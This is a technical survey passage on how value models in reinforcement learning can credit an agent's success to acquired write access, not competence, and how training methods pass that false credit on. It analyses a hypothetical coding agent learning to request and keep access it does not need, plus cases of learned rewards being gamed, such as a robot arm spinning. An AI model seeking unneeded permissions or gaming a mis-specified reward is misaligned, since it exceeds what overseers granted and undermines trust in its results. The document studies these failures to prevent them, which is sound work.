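Two value models from 2026 receive explicit information about the policy they evaluate. V0, from Zhang and colleagues, predicts whether a policy will solve a prompt before the policy writes anything. Its inputs are the prompt and a record of 256 other prompts, each marked with the policy's success or failure. An ordinary value model stores what it has learned about the policy's ability in its weights, so trainers have to keep retraining it as the policy changes, whereas V0 needs only a new record. The researchers used V0 to decide how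 many attempts to allot to each training prompt and which of several models should answer a query. A follow-up, *V0.5* (2026), uses V0's predictions in the baseline for policy updates.

Zhang and colleagues trained V0 on results from many policies and expected it to take a shortcut. Let X be the prompt, Y the outcome and H the record of past results. Mutual information, MI, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The information available to V0 splits into two parts:

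MI(Y; X, H) = MI(Y; H) + MI(Y; X | H)

The first part is what can be learned about the outcome from past results alone, which is roughly how strong the policy is. The second is what the prompt adds once V0 has those results. The researchers prove that whenever policies differ in average success, a value model can reduce its training loss by predicting each policy's average and ignoring the prompt. They argue that training will tend to find this solution first because it is easier to learn.

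By the same measure, knowing whether policy A or B ran an episode gives 0.125 bits of information about whether it succeeded. Knowing only whether the policy had write access gives 0.044 bits. Knowing both still gives 0.125 bits, because access was informative only as a sign of which policy was running.

To make V0 use the prompt, Zhang and colleagues added a ranking loss that compares a prompt i that a policy solved with a prompt j that the same policy failed. V0 gives them scores sᵢ and sⱼ, and the loss is −log σ(sᵢ − sⱼ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The loss is small when the solved prompt has the higher score. Adding the same amount b to all of this policy's scores doesn't change the loss, because (sᵢ + b) − (sⱼ + b) is still sᵢ − sⱼ. V0 therefore cannot reduce this loss by learning which policies are strong.

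V0 still needs information about each policy's strength to predict probabilities accurately. Zhang and colleagues consider this information legitimate, and object only when a value model uses it instead of the prompt. They therefore gave the ranking loss a weight of 0.25 and an ordinary prediction loss a weight of 0.75. They mainly measured how often V0 scores a prompt that a policy solved above one that the same policy failed, which would be 0.5 by guessing. The result was 0.705 with the combined loss, 0.686 with the ordinary loss alone, and 0.578 with the ranking loss alone.

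The length of the record mattered more than the choice between the combined and ordinary losses. With 32 past results, V0 scored 0.538 on the same measure, barely better than guessing, and with 512 it scored 0.733. On prompts absent from its training data, V0 scored about 0.70 for each of three model families, while an ordinary value model scored between 0.51 and 0.56.

Neither V0 nor its tests included permissions or trust, so its effect on the influence slope can only be inferred. The record of past results would act as W, the noisy record of competence. It would be a very good record for policies as different as A and B, because their success rates are 40 points apart and the standard error over 256 results is about three points. Most of the slope that comes from differences between policies should therefore disappear.

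The record might also reduce bias within one policy. Zhang and colleagues note that V0 could infer from past results that a policy fails at geometry, even if the new problem is unlike any in the record. V0 could do the same for embedded code if the record contained enough of it. It would be less able to infer a difference that depends on the user or the build system, unless the record included those too.

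If a developer added access to V0's inputs, the ranking loss would compare episodes of the same policy with and without access. Policy B succeeds 80% of the time either way, so the comparison would give access no credit. But the loss cancels only what is constant across a policy, and the agent with uneven skills has access more often on the tasks it does well. For that agent, the loss would reward V0 for using access wherever the prompt and the record did not already reveal the difference in skill.

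### GenAC and the actor's average reward

The second value model is the critic in GenAC, the method that *Bringing Value Models Back* introduces. The critic is a language model that reads a partial solution, reasons in writing, and gives the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the size of the actor (the model in training) and a running average of the actor's rewards. In one prompt, the actor has 8 billion parameters and an average success rate of 0.29. The prompt also instructs the critic to work out the actor's ability from what the actor has written.

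The researchers compared the critic's predictions with success rates that they estimated by completing each partial solution 16 times. The figures below are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Critic | With information about the actor | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, no extra training | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, no extra training | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| The same model after imitating GPT-5's reasoning | 0.137 | 0.164 |
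| The same model after further training on outcomes | 0.051 | 0.058 |

The information reduced GPT-5's error by 21% and the fully trained critic's by 12%. The trained critic probably gained less because it had already learned much about the actor from the actor's results. All the figures come from mathematics problems and a single fixed actor. They show that the information helps a critic judge how likely this actor is to succeed, but not whether it helps a critic tell strong actors from weak ones, which confounding between policies would require.

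The likely effect on the influence slope is again an inference. On data pooled from several policies, a long-run average reward would capture the policy-wide part of competence well but none of the task-specific part. In the example with two equal parts, it would lower the slope from 0.5 to 0.33. With one policy whose average is steady, it would leave the slope unchanged.

Model size would help less, because it predicts competence poorly. Zhang and colleagues tested models on 12 sets of mathematics and science problems. One model with 4 billion parameters solved 65% on average, while one with 32 billion solved 46%.

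Past results and average rewards can also hide a real effect of influence. Suppose access helps, but each policy always has the same level of it. A policy's past results then already include the contribution of access, so the value model can predict reward from those results alone, and its slope on access falls to zero even though β is positive. To separate the effect of access from that of competence, the developer needs episodes in which the same policy did the same kind of work with different levels of access.

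### Pooled returns and the current policy

Some robot developers already train value models on pooled records from deployment. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Their value model learned from all the data collected so far, including human demonstrations, attempts by current and earlier policies, and episodes in which a person took over the controls. The researchers say its predictions lean toward a weighted mix of the returns from the demonstrations and from the learned policy. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies the same method to humanoid robots in shops. Its value model receives only the instruction and the camera images, with no separate input for who or what was controlling the robot.

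These methods worked despite pooling. On some of the hardest tasks, Amin and colleagues' method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. They chose this type of value model because it was simple and reliable, although they knew it was less than ideal in theory.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ALOE* that pooled returns can still mislead training. A value model fitted to them describes a mixture of old policies and human operators, which no single policy could reproduce. For example, if a phone gets stuck halfway into its case, the current policy might recover 20% of the time and a human operator 90%. If each was in control for half of the recorded cases, the pooled value is 55%. Training would then treat getting into this position as much less harmful than it is for the current policy.

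ALOE's remedy is to evaluate what the current policy would do next. Its critic estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in situation s. It learns from recorded steps by moving its estimate toward

r + γ·Q(s′, a′),

where r is the recorded reward, γ is the discount and s′ is the recorded next situation. The next action, a′, does not come from the record. The trainer samples it from the current policy, so the estimate no longer assumes that a human or an older policy will carry on from s′. Learning of this kind can become unstable, because the critic learns from its own predictions about actions that the record may hardly cover. To limit this, Yang and colleagues score actions in blocks of 50 and train several critics, of which they use the lowest estimate.

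ALOE had the highest final success rate on all four robot tasks tested. The paper also tests versions of the method with parts removed, to find the source of the gain. On laundry folding, the full method succeeded 58.7% of the time. A version whose critic ignored the robot's actions reached 50.3%, and one whose critic also learned from pooled returns reached 45.0%. The 5.3-point drop between those two versions isolates the effect of pooled returns, but each figure has a margin of about six points, so the drop is too small to be convincing for this task alone.

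Nobody has applied ALOE to permissions or trust, but its method suggests that the influence slope would disappear. A value model fitted to the pooled record of A and B predicts 72% success with access and 48% without, whichever version is in training. A critic like ALOE's would instead estimate success from the edits that the current version makes. If that version is as weak as A, the estimate should be 40% with or without access, since a bad edit fails whichever version makes it. Differences between policies affect the outcome only through the policies' actions, which this critic takes as input. In practice, the record would have to contain enough similar edits, which is difficult when every edit is a new piece of text.

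The remedy does not correct for causes outside the policy, such as a user's skill, which can raise both access and success. Bruns-Smith shows that when a hidden cause affects both which actions appear in the record and what follows them, estimates of the actions' effects based on the recorded steps are biased. ALOE replaces the next action but keeps the recorded next situation, which would still reflect the user's skill. Access would still predict success even if the critic evaluated the current policy correctly in every other respect.

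## How a mistaken value estimate reaches the policy

A value model that overrates access changes the policy only through updates that use its predictions. Some training methods cancel the error, while others pass it on in full or multiply it.

To compare them, suppose the coding agent can ask for write access at the start of a task. The engineer always agrees, the access lasts until the task ends, and asking reduces the reward by 0.05 because it interrupts the engineer. As with policies A and B, access has no effect on success, so asking lowers the expected return by 0.05. But the value model, having learned from the pooled record of A and B, predicts a value 0.24 higher with access than without. We call this false gap b.

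### Subtracting a baseline

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters after each batch of episodes. For every action a that the policy took in a situation s, they compute ∇log π(a | s), the direction of change that makes the action more likely, and multiply it by the estimated advantage. In the simplest case, the estimate is the full observed return minus a baseline f(s), which may be the value model's prediction. The baseline's average contribution to the update is

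Σₐ π(a | s) · ∇log π(a | s) · f(s) = f(s) · Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = f(s) · ∇1 = 0.

The first step uses the fact that π · ∇log π = ∇π, and the second that the probabilities of all actions sum to 1. Since the probabilities can't all rise together, a baseline that shifts every action's advantage by the same amount has no effect on the policy on average. For example, if the agent asks for access 30% of the time, a request moves its log-odds of asking by +0.7 per unit of advantage, and a non-request moves them by −0.3. The average contribution of a baseline of any size is therefore proportional to 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.

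Schulman and colleagues prove the result for any baseline that depends only on what happened before the action, so errors of any size in the value model's predictions for situations with access don't change the average update. Suppose policy B succeeds 80% of the time in a situation where the value model predicts 0.72. Successes get an advantage of +0.28 and failures get −0.72, for an average of +0.08. On average, training makes whatever B did slightly more likely, but it does this for every action in proportion to how often B takes it, so the effects cancel.

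The proof requires that the baseline not depend on the action it helps to judge. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) warns that a baseline whose contribution does not average to zero can lead the policy to a worse solution. The proof also requires that the actions come from the policy being trained. Suppose a trainer reuses the record of A and B, in which A asked for access in 20% of its episodes and B in 80%. The average return was 0.67 after a request and 0.48 otherwise. Updates based on these returns would credit asking with the difference of 0.19, even without a value model.

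Trainers can correct for this by weighting each action by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the version that took it. This gives A's rare requests more weight and B's frequent ones less, so the weighted average success rate is 60% with or without a request. Dividing instead by the pooled probability of asking, 50%, would not remove the false credit.

### What changes in a finite batch

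The baseline's contribution is zero only on average. When policy A has access, it succeeds 40% of the time but the value model predicts 0.72, so its average advantage is −0.32. A small batch in which A happened to run the tests every time would make running the tests less likely, because A did worse than the value model predicted. This effect averages out over many batches but adds noise.

A baseline can also reduce a learner's reliance on spurious associations. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) describes a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other. The agent starts near the key and earns 1 for reaching the door with the key and 0 for reaching it without. It loses 0.01 per step. A practised agent nearly always has the key by the time it nears the door, so it can learn to rely on its location and ignore whether it has the key. An agent with this habit fails when it starts beside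 the door. This problem, called policy confounding, can arise without a common cause such as competence.

Suppose the value model sees only the agent's location. Suau proves that the advantage of taking action a in the full situation s is then

A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | location)) · (Q(s, a) − Q̃),

where P is how often that combination of situation and action occurs at the location, and Q̃ is the average expected return of the other combinations there. Rare combinations therefore get larger advantages than common ones. For a policy that picks the best action 90% of the time, moving right beside the door has an expected return of 1 with the key and 0 without it, but the advantages are +0.006 and −0.994. Training on raw returns would keep reinforcing the common move and learn nothing from the rare failure.

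Suau trained agents in three small grid worlds, with ten random seeds each. The agents trained on advantages did well both in the original worlds and in versions that forced them off their usual path. The agents trained on expected returns did poorly in the changed versions, though larger batches helped these agents in two of the three worlds. In the corridor world, rescaling the advantages within each batch, which Suau notes is common in PPO implementations, removed the benefit of using advantages.

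The baseline in Suau's analysis omits the true cause of success and still helps, so a value model can be useful without being causally correct. But Suau designed the worlds to expose policy confounding and draws no conclusion about complex ones. The theorem also assumes that Q comes at least partly from observed returns. It fails if Q comes instead from a learned model that sees only the location.

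### Bootstrapping and the parameter λ

With bootstrapping, the value model also predicts what follows an action. The one-step estimate of the advantage is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the immediate reward, γ the discount and s′ the next situation. If e(s) is the value model's error in situation s, the estimate is wrong by γe(s′) − e(s) on average. The error e(s) belongs to the baseline and cancels. The other error does not, because the action affects which situation comes next. Asking leads to a situation with access, which the value model overrates by b compared with a situation without access. Without discounting, the estimated gain from asking is 0.24 − 0.05 = +0.19.

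Schulman and colleagues' generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds later one-step estimates with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ ranges from 0, where only the one-step estimate remains, to 1, where the predictions for later situations cancel and leave the full return minus the baseline.

For values in between, the size of the error follows from collecting the terms for each prediction. Without discounting, V(sₜ₊₁) appears in δₜ with weight 1 and in δₜ₊₁ with weight −λ, so its error counts 1 − λ. An error m steps ahead counts (1 − λ)λᵐ⁻¹. *SeeUPO* (2026) uses the same weights to bound the bias of GAE. If access lasts for n steps before the episode ends, the false gap enters the advantage as

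b(1 − λ)(1 + λ + … + λⁿ⁻¹) = b(1 − λⁿ).

The sum stops there because trainers set the value after the final step to zero, as *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on training a language model, does. The gain that training would estimate from asking for access, after its cost of 0.05, is as follows:

| λ | Access lasts 5 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | +0.004 | +0.19 | +0.19 |
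| 0.99 | −0.04 | +0.10 | +0.19 |
| 0.999 | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.10 |
| 1 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

At λ = 0.95, the estimate turns positive when access lasts five steps. It then has the wrong sign, so training makes the agent more likely to ask for access it doesn't need. The same error discourages the agent from giving access back, because the estimated advantage of returning it with n steps left is too low by b(1 − λⁿ).

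*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.95 and no discounting as the standard setting for language models, explaining that the value model becomes accurate after initial training. That accuracy offers little protection here, because a value model can predict outcomes accurately and still confound competence with acquired influence. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) notes that a smaller λ can reduce noise but makes the estimate more sensitive to the value model's errors.

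Trainers accept this sensitivity because lower values of λ often work better. Schulman and colleagues usually got the best performance on simulated robot tasks with values between 0.9 and 0.99. They consider bias more harmful than noise, because a biased method may settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data.

Even with λ very close to 1, much of the gap can enter the advantage when episodes are long. *Le Critique* (2026) compares λ = 1 with λ = 0.999888, chosen so that the first token of an 8,192-token response keeps about 40% of the final signal. The other 60% comes from the value model's predictions. The lower λ significantly improved reward, although the paper's main experiments use λ = 1 to avoid bias. With the lower λ, if the agent asked for access at the first token, 0.144 of the false gap would enter the advantage, and the estimated gain from asking would be +0.09. The estimated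 gain would turn positive once access lasted about 2,100 tokens.

Some trainers adjust λ to the length of the response. According to *Le Critique*, this should work better than a fixed value. If they always kept 40% of the final signal, 60% of the gap would enter at every length. With the same λ, more of the gap enters when each token counts as a step than when each tool call does, because a task might have 50 tool calls but 20,000 tokens.

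### Episodes that end before the outcome

Some deployment outcomes take months to arrive. Cursor updates its coding agent within hours, but a customer may decide only once a year whether to renew a contract. A trainer who wanted to use renewals and still update the policy that quickly would have to do so before most outcomes were known, and could use the value model's predictions in place of the missing outcomes in unfinished episodes.

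If the trainer cuts an episode off after k steps, the estimate at λ = 1 is

Âₜ = rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + V(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ).

If the agent gained access at the start and still has it at the cutoff, V(sₜ₊ₖ) is too high by b, and no observed outcome corrects it. The estimated gain from asking is therefore +0.19 even at λ = 1. A lower λ doesn't help, because it shifts weight from the last prediction to earlier ones that are too high by the same amount, and the weights still add up to 1.

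*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) extends GAE to unfinished responses, so that training can proceed while the language model is still generating them. Song, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Partial Advantage Estimator for Proximal Policy Optimization*, found that cutting episodes off causes large bias in GAE. They reduced this bias in simulated robot control and a strategy game by using only some of the estimates from each unfinished episode. Their method would not remove the false gap, because the estimate for an access request contains all of b if the access lasts until the cutoff, no matter when in the episode the agent makes the request.

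Scoring unfinished episodes as failures avoids relying on the value model's prediction but introduces a different error. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which about 40% of responses initially exceeded the length limit and received an accuracy reward of zero. The report warns that this may introduce bias, since nobody knows whether those responses would have been correct. If access led the coding agent to run longer tests, scoring unfinished episodes as failures could make access look harmful.

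### Why complete episodes cancel the error

The value model's error cancels over a complete episode for the same reason that some added rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied this form of reward shaping, in which a trainer adds extra reward to guide learning. As Schulman and colleagues restate it, the new reward is

r̃ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the potential Φ can be any function of the situation. The agent receives a bonus when it moves to a situation with a higher potential and pays the bonus back when it leaves. Over a complete episode, the intermediate potentials cancel. If the final potential is zero, the discounted return from situation s changes by exactly −Φ(s), whatever the agent does next. All policies lose the same amount from that starting point, so the best one remains the best.

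If a trainer uses the mistaken value model as the potential, the agent receives an extra 0.24 when it gains access and loses 0.24 when the episode ends. Asking for access therefore still has a net effect of −0.05.

With this choice of potential, the shaped reward r̃ equals the one-step estimate δ. Schulman and colleagues therefore describe GAE as a sum of shaped rewards with a steeper discount, γλ instead of γ. At λ = 0.95, the agent gets credit for the whole 0.24 bonus at once, but an equal deduction 100 steps later counts for only about 0.001. The difference is b(1 − λⁿ), as before. Cutting off an episode removes the deduction, because the prediction at the cutoff leaves the potential above zero.

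Other kinds of bonus don't cancel even without a cutoff. If a trainer rewarded the agent for gaining access but didn't penalize it for losing access, the agent could repeatedly give up access and ask for it again.

### Judging actions directly

An action-value critic estimates Q(s, a) without first predicting the value of the next situation. If A asked for access in 20% of its episodes and B in 80%, a critic trained on their pooled returns would estimate 0.67 for asking and 0.48 for not asking. The whole false gap would enter the policy update as an estimated gain of +0.19 from asking.

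GAE lets trainers reduce such errors by raising λ, but Schulman and colleagues note that a learned Q-function allows only high-bias estimates. One-step estimates were too biased to work well in their experiments, and they expected similar trouble with learned Q-functions. They acknowledge that other researchers had made such methods work, though on control problems with far fewer dimensions.

Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2026) describe in *IADD-TR* how a policy's own data can mislead such a critic. A self-driving car accelerates near the start of a route and brakes near its destination. In its data, braking is therefore associated with being far along the route, and a model may wrongly learn that braking moves the car forward. The critic also has little data on what happens when the car accelerates near the destination.

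The correction trains the critic to give accurate policy updates, not just accurate predictions. It adjusts the critic using the critic's remaining errors, scaled by the recorded probability of each action. In theory, the estimated update is right if either the critic or those probabilities are right.

For A and B, recording how likely each version was to ask for access would provide some of the necessary information. It would not be enough if the critic also used bootstrapping, because the critic would still have to learn the value of having access from records in which engineers decided who had it. Nobody records the probability that an engineer will grant access.

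### Training on advantage labels

The robot policy π\*0.6 learns from advantages without policy gradients. Amin and colleagues label each recorded action as having a positive or negative advantage and train the policy to imitate the actions, with the label as an extra input. When the policy is controlling the robot, they give it the positive label, so it favours the kind of action that had that label in training.

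In the stage that uses the robot's own attempts, they estimate the advantage from the rewards over the next 50 steps plus the value model's prediction at the end of those steps, minus its prediction at the start. *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) derives the bias of a K-step estimate as approximately

γᴷe(sₜ₊ₖ) − e(sₜ),

where the later error belongs to the situation K steps ahead. The paper concludes that discounting makes the bias small if errors at different steps are not systematically correlated. Amin and colleagues use no discount, however, and an error about access would be the same at every step. If the coding agent asked for access and kept it for 50 steps, the whole gap would enter the estimate. Asking would get +0.19 and a positive label if the threshold were, say, 0.1. It would then have the same label as an action with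 a true advantage of 0.5.

Even an error in the baseline alone can matter, because labels depend on a threshold. Suppose two edits have true advantages of +0.05 and −0.05 and the threshold is 0. If the value model overrates the situation by 0.1, both edits get a negative label, and the policy can't learn which was better. In a policy-gradient update, the same error would cancel on average. The earlier stage of π\*0.6's training uses returns from complete episodes, so value errors enter only through the baseline.

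Amin and colleagues reduce some errors by setting a separate threshold for each task, usually so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts is labeled positive. An error that raised or lowered every estimate for a task by the same amount would not change any labels. Separate thresholds would not help with the coding agent if its access varied within a task. In their experiments, robots trained on the labels folded far more laundry per hour than robots trained on the same data with a version of PPO or another common method. The robots had no permissions to acquire, so the experiments do not test how the method handles false credit for access.

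### Paying the agent its predicted value

A trainer could also use the value model's prediction as the reward at every step, perhaps because real outcomes are slow or scarce. Reward shaping subtracts the bonus for access when the episode ends, but here the agent would keep an extra 0.24 from every step. Over 100 steps this adds up to 24, compared with a reward of 1 for completing the task.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how this can go wrong even when the predicted values are correct. Its example has three situations. In the common situation, the reward is 0 and the agent usually has to wait a long time before it can leave. It then reaches an instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. It can stay there as long as it likes or move on to a terminal goal, where the reward is a large number M. After the terminal goal, it returns to the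 common situation.

The instrumental goal has a high value because it leads to M, but it has a low reward. Suppose M is 20 and leaving the common situation takes 100 steps on average. An agent that keeps moving gets a total reward of about 19 every 102 steps, or 0.19 per step. If a mistaken reward function gives 1 instead of −1 at the instrumental goal, the agent can get 1 per step by staying there, compared with 0.21 for moving on. Under the true reward function, staying gives −1 per step, which is the worst possible result.

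Marklund and colleagues say that a reward function r̂ conflates reward and value if, after shifting and rescaling, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV\*,

where r is the true reward, V\* is the value under the best policy and β is greater than 0. Their first theorem applies to the three-situation example. However small the minimum degree of conflation β, if M is large enough and leaving the common situation takes long enough, every policy that maximizes r̂ earns an average true reward of −1.

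Keeping write access can resemble an instrumental goal if the access helps the agent finish tasks. When the value estimate is confounded, access may not help at all, but a reward based on the value model would still reinforce keeping it.

The same mistake can arise when a trainer learns a reward function from people's choices. Suppose an engineer compares two short extracts from an agent's work and prefers the one that seems more likely to lead to a good result. A common learning method assumes that people judge only the reward within each extract. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons between single steps that connect all the situations, this method learns a reward equal to the person's value estimate plus a constant. Longer extracts would produce a mixture of reward and value. The proof holds even if the person's estimate is wrong, so an engineer who believed that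 access leads to success could pass that belief on to the reward function.

The three-situation result depends on one situation with high reward that the agent can't visit often, and another with high value where the agent can stay while receiving little reward. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems in more complex environments but have not proved a general theorem. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real reward functions.

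### Methods without a critic

GRPO has no value model that could overrate access. It samples several responses to the same prompt and computes each one's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If some responses ask for access and others don't, their rewards will differ by the true −0.05 on average, because the same policy wrote them all in the same starting situation.

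The group average includes the response's own reward, so it isn't strictly independent of the action. Before the division, this multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of responses, but leaves its direction unchanged. A related method, RLOO, avoids this by leaving the response's own reward out of the average.

This protection depends on how the trainer forms the groups. If a trainer grouped episodes from A and B together because there was only one attempt at each task, the average success rate would be 60%. Episodes with access would succeed 12 points more often than this and those without access 12 points less often, so the 24-point gap would return. GRPO also can't distinguish better work from lenient scoring.

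Training without a separate critic could still affect an estimate of success inside the language model. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for such an estimate in Qwen3-8B, using 300 artificial conversations in which an assistant tried to work out a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs. They compared the model's internal activity before and after the text satisfied the rule, and found a direction that seemed to indicate whether the model was on track. This direction also distinguished text before and after success well for 25 rules they had not used to find it.

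They then changed the activity along this direction while the model worked. Increasing the indicated value made the model reconsider its approach less often on mathematics problems and write fewer comments in its code. Decreasing the value had the opposite effects.

Preference training changed the internal value too. The researchers trained 50 copies of the model to choose a particular word from a list, using a method that has no critic. The preferred word had the highest internal value among the options in 21% of trials before training and 36.2% after. When the researchers told some of these models to use their preferred words in function and variable names, the models wrote shorter code with fewer comments.

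If training repeatedly rewarded an agent while it had write access, access might similarly raise its internal value, and the agent might check its work less often when it had access. Jiang and colleagues did not test this, and their results give less reason to expect the agent to seek access. Preferred words did not gain value in the same way when they appeared in the user's message, and raising a word's internal value there did not make the model choose it more often. The direction seems to reflect confidence in what the model is already doing. Most of the evidence comes from one fairly small model, and the researchers warn that the direction may partly reflect the artificial conversations they used to find it.

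### GenAC and reward hacking

*Bringing Value Models Back* argues that value models resist reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward without doing what the trainer intended. It reasons that value estimates act as a baseline and so leave the training objective unchanged on average. In GenAC, the actor uses λ = 1 and no discount, so the baseline proof applies to a complete episode. A false gap of 0.24 in the critic's predictions would then, on average, give the policy no credit for asking for access.

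Some details of GenAC weaken the guarantee slightly. Its actor learns with PPO, which stops pushing an action's probability further once it has changed by 20% within a batch. The sign of the advantage determines whether this limit applies to an increase or a decrease. A wrong baseline can change that sign, so its effects may not cancel exactly after the first update on a batch. GenAC also rescales advantages within each batch, the step that removed the benefit of advantages in Suau's corridor.

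The argument fails at λ = 0.95, or when a trainer uses a predicted value for the rest of an unfinished episode, so it does not extend to value models in general. A baseline also cannot correct a faulty reward, such as one from lenient scoring. The table compares the methods for b = 0.24, a penalty of 0.05 for asking, and access that lasts 100 steps. The true gain from asking is −0.05 in every row.

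| Use of the value estimate | False credit for access | Estimated gain from asking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline with full returns from the current policy | None on average | −0.05 |
| One-step bootstrapping | b | +0.19 |
| GAE over a complete episode | b(1 − λⁿ) | +0.19 at λ = 0.95; −0.05 at λ = 1 |
| Unfinished episode closed with a prediction | b at any λ | +0.19 |
| Shaping over a complete episode, with full returns | None | −0.05 |
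| Action-value critic trained on pooled returns | b | +0.19 |
| Advantage label with a 50-step lookahead | b before the threshold | Positive label if the threshold is below +0.19 |
| Predicted value paid as reward at every step | b × n | +23.95 |
| No critic, with groups from one policy and prompt | None | −0.05 before rescaling |

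## Experiments in which learners mistook a correlate for a cause

There appears to be no published experiment in which a value model attributed an agent's success to its access when the cause was its competence. Researchers have often observed a related mistake called *causal confusion*, in which a learner relies on a correlate of the right answer instead of its cause. In some experiments the learner only used the correlate as a cue, while in others it tried to produce the correlate, as a coding agent would if it asked for write access it didn't need.

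### Imitation and the brake light

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an imagined example of how this can go wrong. Two models learn to drive from the same recordings, except that the dashboard is hidden from one of them. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both models fit the recordings well, but on the road the model that sees the dashboard brakes only when the light is already on, because it has mistaken an effect of braking for the cause.

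To produce this failure, de Haan and colleagues gave learners the expert's previous action as an extra input. Experts often repeat actions, so the previous action predicts the next one. The researchers used two simulated control tasks and three Atari games, and in the Atari games they printed a symbol for the previous action on the screen. For comparison, they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations without this information.

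All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations they had not trained on. But those with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, they played worse than the others even though they predicted the expert's actions better.

The same pattern appears in a driving study by Dequan Wang and colleagues (2019), which de Haan and colleagues cite. A policy that also received the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without it. But when it drove, it covered 46% less distance, needed more than twice as many interventions (2.94 against 1.30) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). Some researchers argue instead that the learner's own actions take it into situations unlike those in the demonstrations, and that this is enough to explain such failures.

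De Haan and colleagues propose fixing this by testing possible causes through intervention. During training, they hide a random subset of the inputs and tell the network which ones are missing, so one network learns a policy for every subset. They then run some of these policies, record the total rewards, and use a regression to find which inputs help. On the two control tasks, this identified the true causes and removed most of the performance gap within tens of episodes. It also worked well in the games. Asking the expert what to do when the policies disagreed helped on the control tasks but not in the games.

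Statistical tests on the demonstrations did not identify the causes. In one control task, the two true causes, a car's position and speed, shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the irrelevant previous action shared 0.654. When the researchers controlled for the preceding situation and action, all three figures fell below 0.03 bits, wrongly suggesting that none of the inputs was a cause. The test failed because the preceding situation and action fully determine the car's position and speed, which therefore add no information.

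Like these learners, a confounded value model would predict new records of the same kind well. However, the imitation experiments show learners relying on a correlate but not pursuing it, since a driver that waits for the brake light before braking does not try to turn the light on.

### Later repairs for imitation

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes causal confusion as a persistent hazard of imitation learning. Each known case has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

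Their own case concerns a large robot model that stays fixed while a small network learns to correct it. The training data come from moments when a person takes over the controls. The correction to learn is

Δ = a_h − a_b,

where a_h is the person's action and a_b is the action that the robot model intended. If the small network also receives a_b as an input, it can produce the −a_b part by copying. The robot model's action then cancels out, and the small network has to learn the person's whole action by itself. Guo and colleagues prove that this training problem is equivalent to ordinary imitation of the person, however much data there is. A small network cannot learn the whole action from a few takeovers, so the large model's ability goes to waste.

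The paper's solution is to leave a_b out of the inputs. With this design, a robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10.0% to 53.3% after two hours of human data. This compares the robot with and without corrections, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from leaving out a_b.

A developer could similarly hide an agent's permissions from a value model. But the agent's transcript would often reveal them anyway, and if it did not, the value model could not account for any real benefit of access.

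Testing subsets of inputs is difficult with images. The image encoder in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) produces 153,600 numbers, which gives 2^153,600 possible subsets. The paper's policy succeeded only 2% of the time when it received every input, which the paper suggests may be partly because it was trained too little with the full set. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked to guide the network toward the relevant parts of an image.

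*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state of episodes to help identify and hide misleading inputs without consulting the expert or knowing the reward. In two simple control tasks, the resulting policy performed nearly as well as one whose misleading inputs the researchers had removed by hand.

### Learned rewards and attempts of unequal skill

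In preference learning, a network learns a reward function from comparisons between pairs of attempts, and a policy is then trained to maximize it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found that such policies can pursue a correlate of the intended goal.

They trained an expert on each of several simulated tasks and then produced attempts of unequal quality by replacing between none and all of its actions with random ones. The true reward decided which attempt in each pair was better, so the labels contained no human error. The results with 52,326 comparisons were as follows:

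| Task for the robot arm | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward function gave the worse policies higher scores. In the reaching task, it gave 45.0 to the policy trained on it and 3.4 to the policy trained on the true reward. Policy training had therefore succeeded in maximizing the learned reward, but that reward was the wrong objective.

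The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the training data, faster joint movement had correlated with slightly higher reward, so the learned function rewarded speed slightly. Spinning raised the speed far beyond anything in the data, which turned this small reward into a high score. In the feeding task, most attempts had approached the mouth from the front. The learned function rewarded movement in that direction even after the spoon had passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head.

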